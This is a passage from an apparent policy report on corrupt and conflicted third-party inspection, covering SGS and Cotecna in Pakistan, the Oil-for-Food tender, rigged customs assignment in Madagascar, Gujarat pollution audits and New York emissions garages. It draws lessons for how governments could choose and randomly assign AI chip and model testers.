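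Devaud could not have convicted anyone of bribing a foreign official, because Swiss law did not make that a crime until May 2000. He reasoned that the firms would not have given up millions of dollars for nothing, and that an honest prime minister would have obtained the money for Pakistan as a discount. On the investigators' figures, the discount would have cut the fee from about 0.85 to 0.76 percent of the value inspected. Pakistan could lose much more if a firm that owed its contract to the finance minister's family hesitated to report the family's friends for under-invoicing, though Devaud's order contains no evidence that either firm spared anyone.

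### How the criminal cases ended

The Lahore High Court (1999) convicted Bhutto and Zardari in April 1999, sentenced each to five years in prison and fined them $8.6 million. Tapes of a telephone conversation then surfaced. According to The Express Tribune, they recorded the trial judge, Malik Qayyum, receiving instructions to speed up the case. The Supreme Court set aside the convictions in April 2001 and ordered a new trial.

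A Pakistani court acquitted Zardari, by then a former president, on 24 November 2015 (The Express Tribune, *NAB acquits Zardari in SGS-Cotecna references*, 2015). Dawn reported that the prosecution's documents were incomplete and photocopied. A court had already acquitted A. R. Siddiqi, the former head of the revenue board, whom prosecutors had accused of negotiating the SGS contract for the couple's benefit.

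Bhutto appealed in Geneva against the 180-day suspended sentence Devaud had given her. In November 2003 her spokesman announced that a police tribunal had quashed it, according to Dawn. Swiss prosecutors charged her again, but she died in 2007 without a final judgment against her. In May 2008 Qayyum, the judge who had convicted her, wrote to the Swiss authorities that officials had awarded the contract in good faith, and Geneva's prosecutor closed the case that August. Massey had been under formal investigation since 1998, but the prosecutor had dropped his case in June 2001 on "grounds of public interest", without deciding whether he had done anything wrong.

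Zardari's acquittal means prosecutors failed to prove their case with the papers they brought to court. Neither the acquittal nor the quashed convictions settle whether the payments were made.

### SGS v. Pakistan

Pakistan's president dismissed Bhutto in November 1996 on accusations of corruption, as Dawn's *Swiss judge convicts Benazir, Asif* recounts. On 12 December the government gave SGS three months' notice of termination. According to ICSID's *Decision of the Tribunal on Objections to Jurisdiction*, the contract allowed either side to leave in this way after the first full year, so Pakistan did not have to prove fault. The timing suggests the new government wanted to be rid of Bhutto's deal, but the commission letters did not reach the newspapers until the following September.

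Pakistan later argued that SGS had not done the work properly. It demanded back the $43.2 million it had paid for 85,945 inspection certificates, or about $500 each. SGS replied that it had performed the contract in full, that Pakistan owed it $8.4 million in unpaid invoices, and that the accusations were false and politically motivated.

SGS first sued in Switzerland but ultimately lost because Pakistan had sovereign immunity. In 2001 it turned to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration centre, under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Pakistan. Pakistan objected that a firm inspecting goods abroad had made no investment in Pakistan. The tribunal rejected that argument in August 2003, as Dawn reported. It agreed to hear SGS's claims under the treaty, but not those based only on the contract.

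The International Arbitration Forum's *SGS Société Générale de Surveillance S.A. v. Islamic Republic of Pakistan* lists a settlement in May 2004, and the tribunal recorded the end of the proceedings that month. Lawyers still cite the decision on the reach of investment treaties, but the tribunal made no findings of fact and never ruled on whether SGS had inspected well, whether Pakistan had ended the contract lawfully or how SGS had won it.

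### A low bid for Iraq

From 1996 to 2003, the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq, then under UN sanctions, sell oil to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods. The money went through a UN-controlled account, and a private firm authenticated the goods as they entered Iraq. UN officials chose Lloyd's Register as the first firm for political reasons, although Bureau Veritas had bid less. When Lloyd's raised its daily rate for an inspector from $529 to $770, the UN put the contract out to tender again.

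Cotecna badly needed the contract. It had lost its contracts in Pakistan and Nigeria in 1997, and Massey later said the company was "starving". According to the *Second Interim Report* (2005) of the Independent Inquiry Committee, led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, Cotecna bid $499 a day, or $4.9 million for six months. The next bid was $5.8 million, and SGS asked for $10.3 million. UN rules required officials to take the lowest acceptable bid, and Cotecna won in December 1998.

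New UN rules also required officials to examine a bidder's finances and consider any criminal charges, but they never asked Cotecna for the questionnaire or the financial statements. The UN's file on Cotecna held nothing newer than 1996, when the company had given Pakistan's finance ministry as its main reference. A credit report listed no significant lawsuits, and Switzerland's mission to the UN endorsed the bid without mentioning that a Swiss magistrate was investigating Cotecna's chief executive. *The New York Times* had put the Pakistani allegations on its front page that January, yet none of the officials who chose Cotecna knew of them. Several told the committee that they would have looked into the allegations if they had known.

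They also did not know that Cotecna was paying Kojo Annan, the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, as a consultant. The committee found no evidence that the Secretary-General had influenced the award, and found the evidence "not reasonably sufficient" to show that he knew of the bid. It concluded that Cotecna won because it was the cheapest. In September 2005 the committee reviewed new evidence, including signs that Kojo Annan had tried to help Cotecna win and a document suggesting that his father may have heard of the bid. It did not change its findings, according to a summary on ReliefWeb.

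The committee was harsher about what came afterwards. In January 1999, a newspaper revealed Kojo Annan's job at Cotecna, and the UN's inquiry into it lasted one day. The committee thought that Cotecna would probably have lost its contract renewals if the UN had investigated properly. Cotecna said that Annan had left, but it kept paying him until February 2004, partly through other companies. Massey gave the committee false statements about this.

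The price did not stay low either. Within days of signing the contract, the UN added $356,000 for equipment. It later agreed to raise the daily rate to $600 so that Cotecna could recover the $320,000 it had spent repairing its camps. UN auditors estimated that the higher rate brought Cotecna $721,029 more than the repairs had cost.

The committee's *Third Interim Report* describes a bribe that Alexander Yakovlev, the procurement officer who handled the tender, solicited in connection with a different contract, for inspecting Iraq's oil. Volcker said at the time, in a statement carried by Fox News, that investigators were still examining Yakovlev's role in the Cotecna award.

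### What the inspectors were hired to check

Even a flawless inspector would have missed most of the fraud in the programme. Iraq demanded kickbacks from its suppliers and disguised them as fees for inland transport or after-sales service. A factory selling Iraq $100,000 worth of pumps could bill the UN account for $110,000 and return $10,000 to Baghdad. An inspector at the border would count the pumps and correctly certify that they had all arrived.

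Customs experts at the UN were responsible for checking prices. In *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the committee criticised their lack of expertise and their unclear authority to reject overpriced contracts. The committee linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to Iraq. However, it cautioned in *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) that a company did not necessarily know about a payment made on its contract. Iraq received $1.8 billion from kickbacks and illegal surcharges on oil.

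Smuggling outside the programme, which the inspectors had no mandate to check, brought in about $11 billion, or about six-sevenths of the illicit income. Some of that oil would have left Iraq illegally with or without inspectors, so the figure does not measure how much illicit trade the inspections displaced.

The same report covers the bribery of an inspector at Saybolt, the firm that checked Iraq's oil exports, in a scheme to load extra oil onto a tanker. An employee who takes a bribe to approve a false result is the more familiar risk. Better supervision might have caught this bribery, but it would have done nothing about the kickbacks.

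### Other countries

Cotecna seems to have regarded political connections as an ordinary part of the business. Its employees told the committee it had hired Kojo Annan, then 22, for his connections, and Massey said he had wanted Kojo's connections in Nigeria and Ghana, where the firm had government contracts. When Ghana was about to end its contract in 2002, Cotecna's chairman wrote to Kofi Annan for help. Annan passed the letter to Ghana's ambassador, but Ghana still ended the contract. This was lobbying, and the committee did not call it bribery.

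In Bangladesh, the problem was instead that importers could choose their inspector. Mikuriya, who studied Bangladesh, Kenya, the Philippines and Togo, concluded that the programmes had mixed effects on revenue and integrity. Client governments lacked the capacity to supervise the firms, and the firms had little interest in training customs officers who might replace them. As a result, some countries depended on expensive contracts for a long time.

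Weak control over the firms was therefore common, but few payments to a ruling family have been documented. This record does not show how rare such payments were. The Pakistani payments came to light because investigators obtained papers from the office of the family's Swiss lawyer after a change of government, and few other programmes have been investigated that way.

### Does reputation keep a firm honest?

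The firms' best argument is that a false certificate could cost them far more than one contract. SGS claimed $31.5 million from Pakistan for the early end of its contract and $213 million for damage to its reputation. Litigants exaggerate, and SGS blamed the damage on Pakistan's accusations, but a firm that values its name anywhere near that highly has a strong reason to protect it. After the letters became public in 1997, SGS laid off Fischer and sold Cotecna back to the Massey family.

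A firm can buy a contract and still do the work well, and these firms could point to results. According to The Express Tribune's *Court decides SGS case after 13 years*, the court that acquitted Siddiqi accepted that the contracts had brought in an extra 27 billion rupees, nearly $7 for each dollar of fees. That figure comes from a criminal trial, not a study of customs revenue, and it is well above Yang's cautious estimate of $2.60 for a typical programme.

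Reputation keeps a firm honest only if clients find out about misconduct and object to it. A minister who is taking a commission already knows, and is very unlikely to cancel the contract over it. In the earlier formula, the chance that this client will punish the firm is therefore close to zero until the government changes. Other clients might still hear of the misconduct, but that risk gives the firm as much reason to be secretive as to be honest. SGS left the original agreements with Schlegelmilch to keep them confidential.

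Other clients did not react strongly after newspapers published the letters. Cotecna had already lost Pakistan and Nigeria as clients, but it won the UN contract about fifteen months after publication and had fourteen government contracts by 2005. SGS remains a leading firm in the trade.

Neither of the usual remedies, internal codes of conduct and regular rotation of contracts, would have helped much here. A code depends on managers to enforce it, and in Pakistan the head of government contracts at one firm and the chief executive of the other signed the commission letters. Rotation can break up a cosy relationship between an inspector and the people it inspects, but it also gives a corrupt minister more chances to sell the contract. When the UN replaced Lloyd's, it hired a firm whose chief executive was under criminal investigation.

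These cases give little reason to rely on reputation to discipline an inspector when the client is corrupt or inattentive, though it may well work when the client is honest and attentive. A government that hires laboratories to test AI chips or models therefore has to safeguard how it chooses them as well as how they test, by asking bidders about investigations and payments to intermediaries and having someone check the answers. The UN had rules for much of this in 1998, but its officials did not apply them to Cotecna.

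## Madagascar: outside data and random assignment in a corrupt customs service

Economists studying preshipment inspection could rarely see what customs officers did with an inspector's report. Madagascar's customs service, however, gave a team from the World Bank and the International Trade Centre access to its records of import declarations, which include an outside firm's advice on each declaration and every change the officer then made. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) measures how officers responded to better information, partly through a randomised trial. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) examines how particular declarations ended up with particular officers.

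### Sixteen inspectors

Customs collects 48 percent of Madagascar's tax revenue, most of it at Toamasina, the main seaport. About 16 inspectors work there in a typical year. They are government officers, not employees of an inspection firm, and each oversees about $17 million in taxes, or 1.3 percent of everything the country collects. The inspectors deal with about 46 customs brokers, the licensed agents who file declarations for importers. Inspectors and brokers belong to the same small-town elite, and many brokers either used to be customs officials or employ people who were.

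Inspectors earn about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's income per head. They also keep 5 to 20 percent of the fines they impose, and the best performers can earn up to $1,000 more each quarter. They therefore have a lot to lose, but in a 2017 survey of inspectors across the country, only 6 percent thought that customs punished unethical conduct, and only 23 percent thought that their colleagues acted with integrity. In the earlier formula, L is large but q is close to zero, and B may be very large too. One very senior civil servant told the researchers that some inspectors took more than $200,000 a year in informal payments, about 18 times their salary, though this is a single person's estimate.

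### GasyNet

The outside firm is GasyNet, which grew out of Madagascar's own preshipment inspection programme. *Madagascar trade*, Fjeldsted's case study for the World Bank's *Doing Business* project, reports that the government signed a four-year agreement with SGS in 2003. For about $16 million a year, SGS was to train the customs service and gradually hand over valuation, classification and inspection to it. Before the agreement expired, the head of customs proposed a joint company to SGS. SGS and the state founded GasyNet in 2006, with stakes of 70 and 30 percent, and it began work in June 2007.

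GasyNet runs the online platform on which traders file their documents, scans containers and assesses the risk of fraud. MIGA, the World Bank Group's political-risk insurer, covered SGS's backing for the new company's bank loans and expected the project to earn the government $1.5 million a year, according to its *Gasy Community Network Services S.A. (G@synet)*. The partnership has lasted, and customs began issuing certificates for new vehicles on GasyNet's platform on 3 December 2026, according to L'Express de Madagascar's *VÉHICULES NEUFS* (2026).

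Importers fund this system through a fee of 0.5 percent of the value of their goods, with a flat rate for small consignments. Unlike importers in Bangladesh, they cannot choose a more lenient firm. But Fjeldsted explains that part of the fee goes to customs, which distributes it among the inspectors, so they share in the income of GasyNet, whose data might expose them. The head of customs defended this, saying that supervisors could withhold the money from poor performers. He also credited the reform with most of a 50 percent rise in customs receipts after June 2007, but trade was growing at the same time.

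### Good prices and small corrections

GasyNet gives each declaration a risk score from 1 to 9 and recommends either a document check or a physical inspection. For about 5 percent of declarations, those it finds most suspicious, specialists abroad also write valuation advice, a documented report on what the goods are probably worth. They use market prices, similar transactions and information from SGS's offices in exporting countries, much as preshipment inspectors did. The customs inspector then decides how much duty the importer owes.

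Valuation advice goes to suspicious declarations, so comparing them with the rest would exaggerate its effect. Chalendard and colleagues instead relied on the variation in how common advice was across months and ports, even for declarations with the same risk score. An importer whose goods arrived when and where advice was common was more likely to face it, for reasons unrelated to his honesty. The method fails if inspectors in those months and ports were also stricter or less busy. The researchers checked for workload, and it made no difference.

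Inspectors recorded fraud in 3.2 percent of declarations without advice, and the advice raised that by 21.7 percentage points. It also increased the tax collected by 5.2 percent and more than doubled the time inspectors took. For the average declaration, the advice brought in $441 in extra tax and cost about $250.

So the advice paid for itself, but it could have raised far more revenue. Importers declared, on average, roughly a third less than GasyNet thought the goods were worth, and inspectors corrected only a small part of the difference. They corrected least when the most tax was due. When an importer declared half of the advised value, inspectors raised the figure by about 22 percent if the tax due was below $10,000, but by only about 10 percent if it was higher. Suppose the importer from the earlier example declares his $100,000 worth of pumps at $50,000. He would owe $10,000 in duty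 on the declared value and $20,000 on GasyNet's value, and a typical inspector would charge him $11,000.

The researchers suspected bribery, because an honest inspector would presumably take more care over large sums. Fear is another possible explanation. Nearly a third of inspectors said that traders regularly threatened them, and a frightened inspector would behave much like a bribed one. GasyNet's prices may also be wrong. The researchers call its advice high quality, but they had no independent measurement of what the goods had cost. For a small set of declarations they could compare GasyNet's price with several others, such as those declared by other importers, and most of the correlations were below 0.5. An inspector who distrusted a high valuation might reasonably raise the declared value only part of the way towards it. Such distrust would explain cautious corrections in general,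 but not why inspectors were more cautious with larger tax bills, unless GasyNet was also less accurate on those.

### The trial

The randomised trial ran from 15 October 2018 to 6 February 2019 in eight seaports and covered only high-risk declarations. It tested information and monitoring separately.

The information came from the customs service's own risk unit, whose colleagues considered it dysfunctional. Until then, the unit had usually copied GasyNet's remarks or written nothing. GasyNet's computers picked 24 declarations at random each working day, and the unit had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them. It was supposed to cite similar past shipments, suggest a price and tell the inspector what to do, such as scan the container. The unit reorganised itself into three teams within two weeks. Its comments more than doubled in length, and far more of them included a price.

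Starting on 5 November, the researchers tagged another 20 to 25 declarations a week for monitoring. When an inspector opened one of these, he saw a warning that customs management would review how he handled it. The warning did not mention any penalty.

The table gives the results for declarations that had no valuation advice from GasyNet. Of these, 992 had detailed comments, 196 had a monitoring tag and 4,733 had neither.

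| Outcome | Average with neither | Effect of comments | Effect of monitoring tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector upgraded to physical inspection | 25.2% | +11.7 points | +7.9 points |
| Inspector had the container scanned | 20.9% | +10.6 points | +9.5 points |
| Inspector recorded fraud | 3.2% | +3.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Increase in declared value | 0.5% | +0.8 points | +0.1 points |
| Increase in tax | 0.7% | +1.0 point | +0.3 points |

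Comments roughly doubled the amount of fraud that inspectors recorded, and cost very little because customs hired nobody to write them. They also made clearance take about 27 percent longer. All of the gain in fraud detection and tax came from comments that cited a price, a weight or a past shipment. Vaguer comments led inspectors to scan more containers but not to find more fraud. Where GasyNet had already supplied valuation advice, the unit's comments had no clear further effect, though only 123 declarations had both.

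The monitoring tags did little. Only the effect on scanning was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. This is weak evidence about monitoring in general. Few declarations carried a tag, and customs had told every inspector that monitoring would increase, so the trial measured only what the tag added to that warning. Inspectors also had little reason to fear the warning. The trial followed a series of strikes and ran through a presidential election, and inspectors may have expected, correctly, that the head of customs would soon lose his job.

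Chalendard and colleagues concluded that corruption had blunted the benefit of better information, for three reasons. First, inspectors recorded more fraud but added little tax, which looked like box-ticking. Customs judged them partly on how many risky declarations they found to be fraudulent, and they could satisfy that measure by recording a small fraud on a declaration that hid a large one. Second, their corrections were smallest where a bribe would be largest. Third, they had little to fear from ignoring the information. The argument depends mostly on the second reason, and the best evidence for it is the valuation advice from before the trial. The trial showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

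French customs records suggest that Madagascar's inspectors left a great deal of money uncollected. *Containing Tariff Evasion* (Anne, Chalendard and colleagues, 2023) used the identification numbers on shipping containers to match French export declarations with Malagasy import declarations from 2014 to 2016. This checks each container against an outside record, which is much more precise than comparing national trade totals. If importers had declared what the French exporters declared, tariff revenue on these goods would have been 24 percent higher. Five importers accounted for three-quarters of the loss, and inspectors' corrections recovered only 1.8 percent of it.

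More than two-fifths of the containers had discrepancies that increased the importer's own bill, so not every mismatch was fraud. But discrepancies tended to be larger where the risk scores were higher, so the inspectors had some warning of where to look. More warning would not have helped if they preferred not to look.

### How to spot a rigged draw

A broker who wants to under-invoice a shipment needs it to reach an inspector who will let it through. To prevent brokers from arranging this, customs software was supposed to send each new declaration to the inspector on duty with the fewest waiting. Faster inspectors would get more declarations, but no inspector should get an unusual share of any one broker's.

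That gives a simple test. In an invented example, an inspector handles 10 percent of all declarations at the port in half a year. Three brokers file 200 declarations each in that time, so she should receive about 20 from each.

| Broker | Declarations filed | Expected to reach the inspector | Reached her | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 23 | 1.5 points |
| B | 200 | 20 | 60 | 20 points |
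| C | 200 | 20 | 2 | −9 points |

Under random assignment the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4. Broker A's 23 is well within the normal range. A number above about 30 would occur by chance only once in a hundred times, so broker B's 60 is practically impossible unless somebody is steering his declarations to her.

Sixteen inspectors and 46 brokers make more than 700 pairs, so a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about seven. The inspector's normal share is also only an estimate. Chalendard and colleagues therefore simulated a thousand plausible sets of shares and flagged a pair only if its count was too high in at least 99 percent of them. On this test, 10.3 percent of declarations at Toamasina between January 2015 and November 2017 went to an inspector who handled far more of that broker's declarations than random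 assignment would predict. A second method, which allowed for working days and types of goods, gave 10.1 percent.

The researchers also ran the test on imports where nobody had much reason to cheat. It flagged none of those that owed no tax and 1 percent of those brought in by trusted traders, whose goods inspectors do not check.

Unusual pairings are not proof of corruption, so the next step was to see what was in the declarations and how the inspectors treated them. For every 10 points of excess share:

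- the risk score was half a point higher, and the declared price was 5.9 percent lower relative to the usual price for the same goods;
- the inspector cleared the declaration about 20 percent faster, or roughly four hours sooner;
- she was 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average of 8 percent.

The inspectors gave the riskiest declarations the least attention. Familiarity between inspector and broker might explain quick clearance, but not why the shipments were riskier to begin with. The results hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how often the two had dealt with each other before.

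They estimate that without the scheme, the flagged declarations would have yielded 26 percent more tax and the port's total tax revenue would have been 3 percent higher. These estimates are rough because they depend on what the goods were really worth. They also leave out any bribes that brokers paid to randomly assigned inspectors, so corruption as a whole probably cost more.

Two inspectors typically accounted for 55 percent of the loss, yet they would have looked like good employees to a manager who ranked inspectors by revenue. In an average half-year, the inspector responsible for the largest losses cost the government $677,000 but brought in $6.5 million, compared with $4.8 million for her average colleague. The rigged draw sent her the most valuable declarations, so she collected more tax than others even while failing to collect much of what was due.

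Most of the rigging happened in the customs IT department. An outside auditor noticed that somebody was using the system's administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year is normal. The auditor also noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT. The port manager could reassign declarations when an inspector was absent, and his reassignments made the pattern worse. One inspector complained to the researchers, "I never get the good declarations".

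### GasyNet takes over the draw

After seeing an early version of these results, the head of customs punished several inspectors, suspended the head of IT and had GasyNet take over the assignment of declarations. GasyNet began assigning them at random with its own software on 18 November 2017. Excess pairings immediately fell to almost nothing, which is the best evidence that they had no innocent explanation.

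Non-random assignments returned about four months later. The people involved had found another route, as importers in the Philippines had done when inspection tightened. Customs IT staff had learned to switch off the automatic message that told GasyNet about a new declaration. Without the message, GasyNet did not know the declaration existed, and the old system could send it to the broker's chosen inspector. In the year after GasyNet took over, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2 percent, bypassed it this way. Many belonged to unsuspecting brokers who happened to file during the few hours when the messages were off.

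Comparing GasyNet's list of the declarations it had assigned with customs' list of those it had cleared was enough to catch this, without any statistics. Any declaration that customs had cleared but GasyNet had not assigned had bypassed the draw. These declarations had risk scores 1.2 points higher than the rest and prices about 20 percent lower relative to the usual price, and they tended to go to the same inspectors their brokers had favoured before the reform. Among declarations that GasyNet did assign, excess pairings stayed close to zero except during a few months of strikes.

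Tax revenue per declaration rose in the first months of the new system, but the gain did not last. The researchers estimated that rigged assignment cost 2.6 percent of revenue over the year, only a little less than before. Customs eventually ended the manipulation with better IT systems. But the bypass ran for about eight months before it was discovered in late November 2018, even though comparing the lists was simple enough to do every evening. It was still running when the information trial began, so some of the new comments may have gone to inspectors whom the brokers had picked.

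GasyNet now had a power that someone might pay to influence, but an auditor could use the same test to check GasyNet. The auditor needs to know only which broker filed each declaration, which inspector handled it and when, and doesn't have to know what the goods were worth or catch anyone taking money. This makes random assignment much easier to police than valuation, because an outsider checking a valuation has to redo the inspector's work. The test would miss corruption if every inspector took bribes on the same terms, because brokers would have no reason to rig the draw and the pairings would look random.

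Detecting a rigged draw also requires many assignments. A government that randomly assigned laboratories to test shipments of AI chips might have enough shipments to notice a pattern. So might a regulator that randomly assigned auditors to many factories, as Gujarat tried for pollution audits. Rigging would be harder to detect with AI models because each developer releases few of them. If there were five approved testers and a developer released four models a year, it would get its favourite tester at least twice in 18 percent of years by chance, so a rigged draw could go unnoticed for a long time. It would be safer to hold each draw in public and to publish both the list of models sent for testing and the list of models released.

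## Gujarat: an experiment in who pays the auditor

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, much as importers in Bangladesh once chose their inspectors. In 2009 the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, let four economists change this for about half of the eligible plants in two cities. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results over the next two years. The economists sent a second team to take the same readings, so they could measure how accurate the auditors were, which the economists who studied customs revenue could not do.

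### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The High Court of Gujarat created the audits in 1996, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. An auditor was supposed to visit each plant three times a year, for about a day each time, and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler gases. The court had foreseen a conflict of interest, so audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for filing a false report.

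Auditors and plants told the economists that an audit report could cost as little as $200, and plants paid an average of about $480. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The Board thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them. Industry groups went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the Board ignored them.

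### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. By random draw, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors and 233 entered a new system, which differed in four ways:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of $900 from a central pool, which the economists had raised money for.
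- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Nobody had warned those auditors that this might happen.

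### False passes

The misreporting was most obvious for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59 percent were. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, while the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range.

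The back-checks did not bunch just under the limit. They would have if plants were cleaning up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met. Auditors also reported too few very low readings, probably because it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure the plant's pollution.

The table covers all eight pollutants in the study.

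| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False passes therefore fell from about 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. These are net figures, because a reading that an auditor wrongly put over the limit cancels out a false pass. Some cheating evidently continued, since auditors in the new system still placed 39 percent of plants just under the limit for particulates, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

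In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system. The result is therefore not explained by more honest auditors volunteering for the new system.

### Emissions

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at both groups of plants, including those that had not filed an audit report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants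 in the comparison group made the effect look larger, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The Board's penalties explain why. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants more than ten times over. More accurate reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only when it had reason to fear that the Board would act on them.

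Plants could also keep auditors out. Between 26 and 36 percent of each group filed no audit report in a given year, although the penalty could be closure.

### Which change mattered?

In the condition for honest reporting, q × L > B, each change affected a different part of the auditor's calculation.

| Change | Term | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lower B | A lenient auditor no longer wins more business |
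| Fixed fee from a central pool | Lower B, higher L | The plant cannot withhold the fee, and the auditor has better-paid work to lose |
| Back-checks | Higher q | A second team may take the same reading |
| Pay for accuracy | Higher L | Inaccurate auditors earn up to $350 less per audit |

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the comparison of false passes comes from the end of the second year, when all of them were in force.

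Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks also seem to have had their own effect. When the colleges began visiting plants that hired their own auditors, recently back-checked auditors became more accurate at such plants, even though they still depended on the plants for business.

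Accuracy pay alone cannot have been enough. The economists estimate that taking proper measurements added about $520 to the cost of an audit, but the gap between the highest and lowest fees was only $350. An auditor who invented every reading and received the lowest fee would still have been about $170 better off per audit than an honest auditor who received the highest. L must have included something larger, most likely the fear of losing the licence.

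Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who faces back-checks but wants the plant to hire it again still has a reason to be lenient, and an auditor assigned at random but paid too little will skimp on measurements. This argument is sensible, but it comes from economic theory and is not a result of the experiment.

### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leadership approved a reform in 2012, but a court also had to approve it because a court had created the audits. The new rules took effect in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee.

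3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped fund the experiment, reports that the 2012 plan included back-checks, but that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the Board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. The plan did not include accuracy pay.

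Gujarat adopted the changes that reduce B but not the one that most directly raises q. An auditor no longer needs to please the plant, but can still save $520 by not measuring anything. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives later figures on accuracy, so the experiment's 80 percent reduction in false passes should not be credited to the system Gujarat runs.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but had not adopted it by 2019. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment, but they also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out, do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. In March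 2026 the ministry chose an agency to run the scheme. According to an undated notice on the National Productivity Council's page *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, application forms for auditors will be available soon.

### Eleven thousand garages in New York

Drivers in New York State choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the period studied, so garages cannot compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations from 2007 to 2010 to examine whether garages competed by being lenient instead.

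They had good reason to, because drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage makes far more from repairs than from tests. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit. A fixed fee does little to reduce B if the customer can take other business elsewhere.

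Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor seems to have had about three times the average effect. New garages, many of which soon closed, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

Cars in areas with many garages might be cleaner, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the local area. They then looked for cases where competition should have no effect if leniency was the cause.

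One comparison group was the 442 stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each other station nearby, whereas a clean comparison would show no change. Perhaps city driving is harder on cars. If so, the true effect of competition on ordinary garages may be larger than the estimate.

A better check uses a difference in New York's rules for older and newer cars. Before a test, a mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several of the car's self-checks, which finish only after the car has been driven for a while. New York allowed two unfinished self-checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so erasing codes worked better on older cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points and had almost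 no effect on newer ones. Older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for any effect, but cleaner cars alone would not easily explain why newer cars showed almost none.

Competition also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Together, these checks make leniency the best explanation, but competitors were not assigned at random and the researchers do not claim to have proved causation.

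The effect of nearby competitors is small. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, compared with nearly two million failures. Total leniency may have been much greater, since drivers can go further than two blocks to find an easy garage. Earlier studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, one of these studies, found the same pattern as in Gujarat, with a sudden drop in the number of readings at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

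In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its garages, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Losing a licence is a heavy penalty, but q for any single false pass can still be tiny. In August 2011, according to Automotive Fleet (2011), the authorities arrested four inspectors in New York City and accused them of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for untested cars. If the accusation was right, they issued an average of about 1,750 false passes each before they were caught.

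### The case for client payment

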